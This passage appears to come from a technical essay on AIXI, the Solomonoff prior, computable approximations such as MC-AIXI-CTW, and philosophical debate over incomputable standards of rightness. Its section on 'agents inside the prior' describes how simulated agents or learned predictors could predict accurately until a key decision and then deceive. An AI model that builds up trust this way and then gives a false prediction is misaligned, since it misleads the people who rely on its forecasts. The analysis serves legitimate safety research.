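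An agent can know a bound on its error before its estimates converge. For instance, the machine that ran its programs for a year could calculate that the unfinished ones would change its comparison by at most 0.4. Such bounds become much weaker when the agent conditions on observations. Suppose the programs that have reproduced everything the agent has seen have a total weight of 2^-120, and programs with a total weight of 2^-100 are still running and might yet reproduce it. The agent bases its conclusions on the finished programs, but the unfinished ones have about a million times their total weight.

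An agent can choose well without knowing the error in every quantity relevant to its choice. The agent that chose between A and B with ε = 0.1 could act well without learning the value of B, because both possible values were close enough to 0.5. In practice, much of the case for an approximation has to come from such facts about the particular decision, or from tests of agents that people have built. Genewein and colleagues think that existing approximations of AIXI, though still impractical, suggest that performance improves in principle with more computing power and data. But Neth argues that different computable approximations of the Solomonoff prior can disagree.

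Unlimited computing power would not guarantee good choices either, because AIXI also has to learn. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. For example, if its prior wrongly makes the right path look dangerous, AIXI may always take the left path and never correct the mistake.

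Leike and Hutter constructed a limit computable agent that explores more. At each step it estimates how much it could learn about its environment in the near future. If that exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while, and otherwise it pursues reward. The threshold and the share of time spent exploring both fall over time. For suitable discount functions, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. But the shortfall at each step is measured against the best value still achievable from that point. An agent that causes an irreversible disaster while exploring can meet this standard perfectly from then on, because nothing else it could do would be better.

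## Objections to the Solomonoff prior as a guide

The agents in these theorems all start from a Solomonoff prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine and is incomputable. Defenders reply that priors from different machines agree in the long run and that computers can approximate any of them. Sven Neth argues that these two replies don't work together.

### Neth's dilemma

The choice of machine affects predictions immediately. After ten zeros, a prior based on an ordinary programming language favours another zero, but a prior based on a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros and then ones" could favour a one. Neth connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds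 are grue" only in a language that has a word for green and needs a longer phrase for grue.

The reply that priors converge depends on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let p and p′ be probability distributions over infinite bit sequences, neither of which gives any finite beginning a probability of zero. The distribution p is absolutely continuous with respect to p′ if every event with a positive probability under p also has one under p′. The total variation distance between them is their largest disagreement about any event A. If p is absolutely continuous with respect to p′, then

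$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_A\,|\,p(A\,|\,E_n)-p'(A\,|\,E_n)\,|=0$$

with probability 1 according to p, where E_n is the first n bits of the data. Someone who believes p should therefore be certain that the two will end up agreeing about everything.

Solomonoff priors meet this condition once they are rescaled into proper probability distributions. By the invariance theorem, each is at least some constant fraction of any other, so they agree about which events are possible. But two of them can disagree forever on some exceptional sequences, and the theorem gives no time by which they must agree on the rest. After any finite number of observed emeralds, one prior may still favour green and another grue. Neth grants for the sake of argument that agreement in the long run is objective enough.

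To approximate the prior, an agent can stop searching for short programs after a fixed time and use the shortest ones it has found. It then acts on a computable probability distribution. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. As in the proof that M is incomputable, a program can run the distribution and always print a next bit that the distribution gives a probability of at most one half, so the whole sequence has probability zero.

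A different computable distribution may give that sequence a positive probability. Absolute continuity then fails, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 proof by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that p must in this case give positive probability to polarisation, in which the distance between p and p′ tends to 1 although both are updated on the same data.

For example, let p′ treat every bit as the flip of a fair coin. Let p give a probability of one half to endless zeros and otherwise agree with p′. After ten zeros, p gives endless zeros a probability of 1,024/1,025. Under p′ that probability is zero, and it stays zero however many zeros appear. Neither distribution is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but by Putnam's argument every computable distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence, as p′ does to endless zeros.

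Defenders therefore have to choose between approximations, which lose the guarantee of convergence, and priors that keep the guarantee but that no agent can compute. Agreeing on a natural universal machine would not be enough, because two ways of approximating the same prior can also differ forever.

One answer is to accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some computable sequences before seeing any data, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. A referee suggested instead that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one and the approximation is just a tool for calculating and reporting it. Neth agrees that this would solve the problem if an agent could have an incomputable prior, but finds it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one. The dilemma doesn't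 trouble subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of personal assumptions.

Neth shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but doesn't show that sensible approximations will disagree about our world. Two agents that use the same finite list of programs, and give every program some weight, do converge on any data that the list can produce. Their convergence depends on a shared assumption about where their data come from.

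### Care weights that no evidence can correct

Suppose that translating programs between two universal machines adds at most 100 bits to their length in either direction. The weight of a universe can then differ between the machines by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. The relative weight of two universes can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, since one description may get 100 bits longer while the other gets 100 bits shorter.

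If the weights are beliefs, this problem is manageable. An observation that is twice as likely in one universe as in the other provides one bit of evidence. Even the largest difference is therefore canceled by 200 such independent observations, which a camera could supply in a fraction of a second.

If the weights measure care, nothing cancels the difference made by the choice of machine. Suppose universe A takes 300 bits on machine U and 380 on machine V, while universe B takes 350 on U and 290 on V. An agent built on U cares 2^50 times as much about A as about B, and an agent built on V cares 2^90 times as much about B as about A. Both could learn every fact about both universes and still disagree. The disagreement affects their actions only when helping one universe means neglecting the other, but care weights are meant for those cases. This dependence on the choice of machine also strengthens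 Dai's doubts about using the prior to measure care.

Oesterheld's method infers preferences only from the structure itself, so the amount of evidence is fixed. A structure of ten cells has a probability of 1/1,024 if the chooser had no preferences and at most 1 under any goal, so it can favour a goal over indifference by at most 10 bits. Changing to a machine that shortens the description of some goal by 100 bits would outweigh this evidence. A brain provides far more evidence than ten cells, but the choice of machine still determines the ranking of goals that fit the brain equally well.

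In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy claims that a similar choice hardly matters. Her glider maximiser needs a code f that translates between bit sequences and histories of the grid. Replacing f with another code g changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of translating between the two codes. A commenter objected that 2^K is a large factor. It is tolerable in ordinary prediction because it causes at most K errors, but here it applies to utilities, which evidence can't correct in the same way. Kosoy replied that the choice of universal machine has an effect of similar size, which becomes negligible for agents with plenty of evidence. This reply defends the prior as a set of beliefs but doesn't answer the objection about utilities.

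She then gave a better argument, using three codes. The first maps 0 to an empty cell and 1 to a live one, the second does the reverse, and the third makes a cell live or empty depending on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The three codes represent the same grid with very different bit sequences, but an agent on the grid affects the number of gliders in much the same way whichever code is used. The commenter replied that someone could design a code to control the agent. Such a code would give extra weight to histories in which some silly action is the right response to what the agent sees, and would hardly be longer than the rule for choosing the silly actions. Kosoy conceded that the weights depend on the code, but said that a universal machine with the same effect would be about equally complex.

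A one-bit change in description length can change a decision, as the earlier example of two universes with indistinguishable copies of the agent shows. Universe B had an eighth of A's weight, so helping A was worth 0.01 and helping B 0.00875. If a new code shortens B's description by one bit compared with A's, B has a quarter of A's weight, helping B is worth 0.0175, and the agent switches. Kosoy's bound still holds, since B's relative weight has only doubled, but a bounded change in the weights can reverse a choice. A change of code is harmless when it multiplies the value of every option by about the same factor. It does this for an agent that can affect only one grid, but may not do so for an agent that has to weigh one universe against another.

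### Universal machines that misdirect AIXI

Evidence can't correct every belief, because an agent gets no evidence about actions it never tries. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter use this fact to construct universal machines that make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter combine the two into a new mixture, which they call the dogmatic prior:

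$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior is still universal because every environment keeps some positive weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to a reward of 0 forever. Even if disobeying earned the maximum reward of 1 in the remaining 1% of cases, its expected reward would be less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as π's expected reward stays above 0.01.

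Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to an agent that gets a reward for every bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π predicts one bit in three correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at that rate, although flipping a coin would get half right. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. Every program on the new machine starts with m extra bits, and each 1 swaps the agent's action at the corresponding step. Because the prior gives every combination of swaps equal weight, every sequence of actions leads to the same predictions. All policies are then optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

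Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and a rule against machines that need long interpreters would exclude some of them. Running an ordinary program on the indifference machine takes m extra bits, which is a lot when the agent's life is long, but on the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 it takes only seven. Simulating the dogmatic machine on an ordinary one also takes a short interpreter, which has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, ε and the policy π, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. The rule also requires a reference machine from which to measure interpreter length, so a machine still has to be chosen. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

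*Bad Universal Priors* largely undermines the claim that AIXI is the best agent on average, because the weights in that average depend on the choice of a particular machine. Under a suitable machine, any computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the best score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls an earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, and cites bad priors as the reason the conjecture fails. These results don't show that a prior based on Python or LISP would be dogmatic, but universality alone doesn't rule it out. An agent with a perfect value specification could therefore still do nothing for its entire life.

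### Agents inside the prior

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the prior may be dangerous even on an ordinary machine, because agents living inside some of its programs could influence its predictions. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and her surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and finds her in it. The second may be shorter, as Christiano warned in 2011. Other programs simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Xu compares these to programs in an awkward language where programmers must type every letter ten times but can use a command to run ordinary Python. The shortest way to write nearly any program in that language is to write it in Python and use the command.

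The inhabitants of a simple universe could discover that their physics has a short program, and that events at certain easily described places therefore affect the prior. They could look for worlds where someone relies on the prior for an important decision, and use the easily described places in their own universe to write out what that person will observe. Their predictions would be correct until the decision came, and then they could write a false one. The deception wouldn't make the program any longer, because the program specifies only their universe and they work out the strategy themselves.

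Xu estimates that about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, might be enough to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a cell to read at regular intervals. His range for such a universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The inhabitants could concentrate on the worlds whose version of the prior favours them, which Xu puts at between one in a million and one in a billion, and on the one decision in a thousand that is important. This would multiply their influence on those decisions by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits, which is still about 90 bits less than the 128 needed to specify their universe.

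In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of the argument, describes another possible reason the simulators' program could be shorter. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its observations come from a computer or a living thing rather than, say, the inside of a star, so a program that models the world directly needs bits to specify where the observations are made. The simulators care only about decision-makers, which narrows the possible locations, so their program needs fewer of these bits.

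Picking one cubic metre out of the observable universe takes about 270 bits. Suppose the simulators need only 100 bits to find the right place, because they consider only places where someone is making an important decision. Their program then needs 228 bits, including Xu's 128, and gets 2^42 times the weight of an honest program that uses all 270. But the honest program could narrow its search in the same way. If it can define a decision-maker in 60 bits, it needs only 160 and easily outweighs the simulators' program. The argument therefore depends on whether defining intelligence directly takes fewer bits than specifying a universe where it evolves, which nobody knows.

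Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, and have enormous computing power to spare. Its inhabitants would also have to care about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want different things. Wyeth adds that moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so a predictor that keeps seeing no interference should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. Dai had argued that simulators could avoid this by abandoning each simulation after they interfere and starting a new one that matches everything the real predictor has seen.

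Michael Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could control the output at all. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, he imagines their universe running on the working memory of a machine that prints its output on a separate tape. The inhabitants can't tell from inside the universe which events cause the machine to print. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0. Cohen's example has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, or 3^80 combinations, and the inhabitants have no evidence for choosing among them.

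Christiano replied in the comments that a program that reads an ordinary camera on Earth needs complicated output rules too, so the inhabitants only have to be easier to read than that camera. They could arrange matter in patterns the size of stars, control the highest-energy events in their universe, build a quadrillion cameras, or do many such things at once. He added that if they were reluctant to devote many resources to this, they could do it with a probability of 1%, which would carry a penalty of only 7 bits for their program. Cohen objected that agents with sensible goals don't act on guesses they can never check or flip coins to decide what to value. He argued that if each step of the story overrides sensible behaviour for a penalty of a few bits, the agents' own reasoning explains very little of the result.

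*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, questions the argument's requirement that the simulators understand a predictor well enough to control it without having the computing power to run it themselves. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. This reply is more convincing for a computable approximation than for the Solomonoff prior itself, which no one in a computable universe could run.

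Some commenters on Wyeth's post thought that a better decision theory might solve the problem, because simulators have no reason to simulate an agent that refuses to be influenced by them. Another commenter replied that the agent can't tell which hypotheses are malign. Its model of the world starts to predict that most of its options will end in disaster, and it has no other model to consult. Opinions still differ widely on LessWrong's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026. In the title of one post listed there, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but adds that this is "not a big deal".

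The danger is greater for some value specifications than for prediction. A program that makes a false prediction loses weight as soon as the outcome is observed. Christiano's method for finding a model of a person, and Leake's for finding a file, use the prior to select an object that then defines what is good. If that object comes from simulators, no later observation counts against it.

### Penalising computing time

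The Solomonoff prior ignores the enormous number of steps it takes to simulate an entire universe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) proposes a speed prior that takes them into account. The paper starts from a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and produces every computable universe as fast as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor. The speed prior assigns a total probability of 1/t to everything this procedure can't compute within time t.

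The best predictions under this prior minimise Levin complexity, roughly the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. A 100-bit program that takes 2^60 steps counts as 160 bits, while a 130-bit program that takes 2^20 steps counts as 150. The Solomonoff prior gives the first program 2^30 times as much weight as the second, but when running time is included, the second gets 2^10 times as much weight as the first.

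The speed prior implies that apparently random physical events, such as radioactive decay, must follow a hidden pattern generated by a short and fast program, because true randomness would take too much computation. It also makes a long future for our universe unlikely, because the upper limit on the probability halves each time the required lifespan doubles. The limit is 1/1,024 for a lifespan of 1,024 times the universe's present age, or about 14 trillion years.

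Under the speed prior, a universe that lasts forever therefore has a probability of zero. This is awkward for specifications like Kosoy's, which assign utilities to infinite sequences, because all of her universes would have zero weight. The speed prior also removes the slow discount she found. Under the Solomonoff prior, a moment 10^100 steps away keeps much of its weight because its date is easy to write down, but under the speed prior everything that takes that long to compute has a total weight of 10^-100. This may be defensible as a belief about which universes exist, but as a measure of care it means that people matter less if their world is slow to compute.

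A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* prefers a simpler approach, in which the agent considers only programs of at most N bits that run for at most T steps, and gives them all equal weight. This predictor is computable, and its total error exceeds that of any program P within these limits by at most about K(P) bits. Two agents that agree on N and T also avoid Neth's problem of permanent disagreement, but their approach has the drawback he identified, because it rules out every pattern that takes more than T steps to compute.

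Another commenter pointed out that they probably rule out our own universe, because simulating its physics exactly would take far too long. The successful programs would then be shortcuts that predict the data without describing the world that produced it. The first commenter accepted this because he only wanted good predictions, and most of science uses approximations anyway. But a utility function over universes needs hypotheses that contain the people it is about, and a program that predicts a camera's next image may not contain any people.

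Time limits also don't clearly exclude programs with goals of their own. The best shortcut could be another learning algorithm, and the critic worried that it might predict well for years while waiting for a chance to serve its goals with a false prediction. The error bound limits the total prediction error, but not when errors occur. Giving the truth a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error, so a bound of 100 bits allows ten such errors, all of which could affect important decisions.

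## Experiments with agents built to approximate the ideal

Limits on the length and running time of programs make Solomonoff prediction computable, and Marcus Hutter applied the same limits to AIXI. Before every action, his agent AIXItl runs all programs shorter than l bits for up to t steps each, and takes the action with the highest provable lower bound on its value. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) notes that such algorithms are not practical in general. There are about 10^30 programs shorter than 100 bits, so a machine that ran a trillion of them per second would need 40 billion years to choose one action. A practical agent therefore needs a much smaller set of hypotheses.

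### Context trees in place of programs

Veness and colleagues built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the two parts of AIXI that take too long to compute. It uses context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, it might give 1 a probability of 0.9 if the last bit was 1, and otherwise look at the bit before that. The agent mixes the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth, at most 96 bits in these experiments, and gives smaller trees more weight. An algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) computes this mixture exactly and quickly.

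MC-AIXI-CTW plans by sampling possible futures rather than considering all of them. In one of the test mazes, actions, observations and rewards take 11 bits per step, so there are up to 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, possible eight-step futures. The agent simulated 500 of them and explored the more promising ones further.

The agent had to learn nine small games without knowing the rules, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and poker with three cards. In a game called Tiger, there is gold behind one door and a tiger behind another. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for finding the tiger, and −1 for listening, which reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so a good player listens again.

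MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. It came close to the best possible score in eight of the games, needing from 2,500 steps of experience for a maze to 5 million for poker. Choosing an action took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds. In poker, the agent's average score per round was 0.06 after rounding, and the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056.

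Planning beyond the first move made little difference in most of the games. Veness and colleagues tried a cruder planner that compares first moves and assumes random play afterwards. In a harder version of Tiger, where the agent must also stand up before it can open a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In the other seven games it fell by at most 0.05.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and whatever is in its line of sight. Nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but Veness and colleagues remark that it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. However, the rewards they list do not include one for catching a ghost. They are −1 for a move, −10 for hitting a wall, 10 for a food pellet, −50 for being caught and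 100 for clearing the maze. Chasing ghosts might have raised the agent's score indirectly, but the agent may have had no reason to do it, in which case better prediction or planning would not have given it one.

In all nine games, the environment sends the agent its reward as a number of at most eight bits. The agent has to predict this number but never has to work out what it should be. An agent with Kosoy's or Christiano's utility function would receive no such number and have to estimate its utility from its model of the world. MC-AIXI-CTW is therefore evidence that a computer can usefully approximate AIXI's beliefs and plans, but does not test whether an incomputable definition of the good can guide an agent.

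Veness and colleagues used AIXI as a guide when they built MC-AIXI-CTW. They treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited, and they designed their agent to approximate its formula. However, they had to depart from it in how the agent explores. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up, but working this out takes far too much computation. MC-AIXI-CTW instead sometimes acts at random while it is learning, at a rate that its designers set separately for each game. They did not expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because context trees of limited depth predict such data badly.

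### Neural networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate a much broader mixture. A network trained to predict sequences from many sources has the lowest average loss when its predictions match those of the Bayesian mixture of the sources. A perfect learner trained on the output of random programs would therefore predict as Solomonoff's prior does, without searching through programs.

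Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, put this into practice. They limited programs to L bits, running time to s steps and output to n symbols, which gives a computable version of the prior:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,l(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-l(p)}$$

Here U^s(p) is what program p has printed after s steps. As the three limits rise, this sum approaches M(x) from below. In the experiments, programs ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences.

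Since nobody can compute M, Grau-Moya and colleagues could not measure how far the networks were from it. They had only a loose upper bound on the ideal loss, calculated from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence, and every network's loss was below it. For a stricter test, they trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which CTW is provably the best predictor. The largest transformer (the type of network used in language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) both matched CTW. As with three-card poker, researchers could confirm that an approximation was close because they could compute the ideal another way.

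The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while the LSTMs did better. Training on random programs improved the transformers' accuracy only slightly on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's method is.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold by changing how often each instruction appears. They proved that the resulting mixture is still universal, because it equals the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine. Changing the prior this way is convenient for prediction, though it would alter care weights.

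*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses random neural networks instead of random programs. Bloem passed noise through them, often several times, and trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer predicted six unfamiliar datasets better than chance. It sometimes beat a Markov model, which predicts from the last few symbols. Larger transformers did better. Bloem points out that nobody can sample from the true universal distribution, because a sampler has to give up on slow programs, which amounts to a time limit.

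Training a network on the output of programs drawn from a fixed Solomonoff-style prior is a slow way to teach it about real data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compared this prior with a generator, a second network that learns which programs to produce. A search for five families of mathematical sequence among 164 million programs from the fixed prior found only arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The generator produced a Fibonacci sequence by round 512 of training, while the fixed prior would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Predictions of text, images and music also improved much faster with the generator. All the networks were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters.

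The generator also needed a value specification. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for sequences that the other network predicted poorly, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes. After trying several alternatives, they rewarded sequences that would push the other network further in the direction it had recently been learning. They chose this reward because it worked in small experiments and did not derive it from the Solomonoff prior.

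Cowsik and colleagues also distinguish patterns that occur in many kinds of data from facts about a particular world. More computing can supply the patterns, but the facts have to come from contact with that world. What people care about is presumably at least partly a matter of such facts, so an agent would need data about people however well it approximated the prior. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) also uses training data without any real text, but replaces the universal machine with a generator aimed at a particular domain.

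Ordinary language models may approximate the same ideal without training on random programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict internet text can be seen as a limited form of universal compression. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction or compression does not establish that a network weights programs by 2^-n. A network could favour statistically simple strings and still miss the short program behind a string that looks complicated. It seems right that low loss alone does not show how a network weights programs, and the objection also applies to networks trained on random programs.

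### Rare environments

A predictor with a low average loss can also predict terribly in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total expected loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most η bits. If environments are drawn from the prior, its average extra error is at most about 0.7η. But in a single environment μ, the error can be on the order of η × 2^K(μ), which doubles with each extra bit of μ's complexity.

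Suppose the ideal mixture gives a sequence of observations a probability of 2^-30. A predictor could guess at random for a million steps after seeing that sequence, and its expected loss would rise by less than 0.001 bits, because a million times 2^-30 is about 0.0009. A test on typical environments would almost certainly miss this failure. But an agent in an environment that produced the sequence would have only random guesses to act on for a million steps, and its utility function might make that environment matter more than all the typical ones.

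Li and Teng show that designers can protect a family of environments by giving it a fixed share of the training data. If that share is a tenth, the part of the bound that comes from imperfect training is on the order of 10η, however rare the family was under the original prior. But the designers have to know in advance which environments matter.

The choice of universal machine also causes trouble here. If two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, a predictor trained with one machine's prior and tested with the other's has an average extra error on the order of c + 4^c η. If c is 100 bits, 4^c is about 10^60, so the bound is useless unless η is extremely small.

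### Agents inside the world they model

MC-AIXI-CTW, like AIXI, exchanges actions and percepts with an environment that can't alter its code. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its model also has to explain the agent's own actions. An obvious way to build this into AIXI is to have the Solomonoff prior predict actions and percepts together, as if one program produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and prove that it can fail even in an environment that just sends each action back as the next percept.

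For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes confident that the next percept will copy its action. It treats its actions as evidence, so a hypothesis that predicts them well gains weight even if it is wrong about the percepts. These sequences are incomputable, so no single program can explain both the actions and the percepts. If the prior is rescaled so that no probability is lost when programs stop printing, joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter chose the actions to cause the failure, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

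They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Reflective AIXI can be computed with such an oracle, so its hypotheses cover worlds that contain it. One reflective oracle is limit computable, which gives this agent a randomised anytime algorithm, but reflective AIXI is still a model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else, including other agents of the same kind. The agents' predictions converge on the truth if their hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. This condition is called a grain of truth.

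An agent's predictions about itself can change what it does. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed does better by not cooperating, whatever the twin does. But if it expects its twin to make the same choice it does, it cooperates to get 3 instead of 1. The Solomonoff prior favors this expectation, because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents. Bostrom's plan for trading with distant AIs depends on similar reasoning by agents that never meet.

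These results about embedded agents are theorems, not experimental findings. The agents learn to predict themselves and one another, but they still receive their rewards as part of what they perceive.

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence that real systems can approach. They measure intelligence by the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable environments and reward functions, weighted toward simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. They acknowledge that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. They suggest training on as much data as possible from sources of interest, but people would again have to decide what is of interest.

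The score measures how well an agent pursues whatever rewards it receives, with no extra weight for reward functions that people would endorse. If the simplest such function takes 1,000 bits more to describe than some trivial reward function, its weight is only about 2^-1000 times as large.

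## Philosophical arguments about standards that no agent can compute

An agent that had to follow an incomputable utility function, with no reward signal, could never fully check its choices against that function. Utilitarians have long faced a similar objection, that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an action. They usually reply that a standard of right action doesn't have to be a method for making decisions.

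### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) calls this an account of what makes acts right, more commonly called a criterion of rightness. Many people assume that the theory comes with a decision procedure of estimating and comparing the consequences of every alternative before acting. Critics pointed out that this procedure defeats itself. Someone who stops to weigh the benefits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, without end. Bales replied that these arguments discredit only the procedure and that the criterion could still be true.

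*Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), a Polish version of the argument, describes someone in a burning building who tries to work out from his body's mass whether jumping from the first floor would kill him. He would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless for dealing with the world. With a true criterion, people would know what to look for and could check their rules of thumb against it.

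Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, goes further and argues that a good consequentialist will often avoid thinking like one. For example, a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentrating will lose her concentration. People avoid an endless regress of calculating whether to calculate by forming habits, such as giving more time to decisions that seem important. Railton also imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton thinks the theory would still be true, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

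R. M. Hare (1981), in *Moral Thinking*, describes an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who works out the best action in every situation. Ordinary people mostly have to rely on simple principles and trained intuitions. When they have time, they use the archangel's kind of thinking to choose those principles. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views like Hare's and Railton's indirect utilitarianism.

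Oesterheld relies on this distinction when he says that his incomputable definition is not a decision procedure for people. But Hare's archangel would need more than superhuman intelligence to apply the definition. Although a person can come closer to the archangel by learning more and thinking faster, a computer would need something like a halting oracle to evaluate an incomputable function exactly, however much speed or memory it had.

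The distinction is also not enough to defend such definitions. Bales himself points out that "acts are right if and only if they have the property of rightness" is a true criterion that helps nobody. An incomputable specification is useful only if somebody can find out that some procedures satisfy it better than others. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise argues that consequentialists can justify a decision procedure only by showing that it leads to good results, which requires applying the criterion they were trying to avoid.

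A proof can sometimes show how well an agent meets a standard that no agent can compute. Leike and Hutter, for example, showed how well certain limit computable agents do by AIXI's standard without calculating what AIXI would do. But that standard is expected reward, and nobody has proved anything similar for a definition like Oesterheld's.

### Ought implies can

According to a familiar principle, nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. At first sight, an incomputable standard seems compatible with this principle, because an agent choosing between A and B can do either, and so can do whichever is better.

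In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), Frances Howard-Snyder argues that this sense of "can" is too weak. A beginner is physically able to make a series of moves that would beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, but she can't beat him, because she doesn't know which moves to make. Similarly, people can be physically able to perform the action that happens to be best without having the ability to do what is best. Elinor Mason agrees that bare possibility is too weak a limit on what a moral theory can require of people. She finds it odd to define rightness by an action's effects centuries from now, even though people do cause those effects.

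Chess is finite, so a program could play it perfectly given enough time, but there may be no program that always meets an incomputable standard. In the earlier choice, A is worth 0.5, and B is worth 0.6 if a program p halts and 0.4 if it doesn't. For any particular p, either the agent that always chooses A or the agent that always chooses B chooses correctly. But no computable agent chooses correctly for every p, and the ability Howard-Snyder has in mind is more like choosing correctly in general than choosing correctly once.

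If "ought" implies "can", an agent can't have a duty always to do what is best under an incomputable utility function. The function could still rank actions, and the agent's duty would be to follow the best procedure available to it. Two agents with different hardware would then have different duties under the same utility function, much as a doctor and a passer-by have different duties at the scene of an accident.

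### Ignorance of distant consequences

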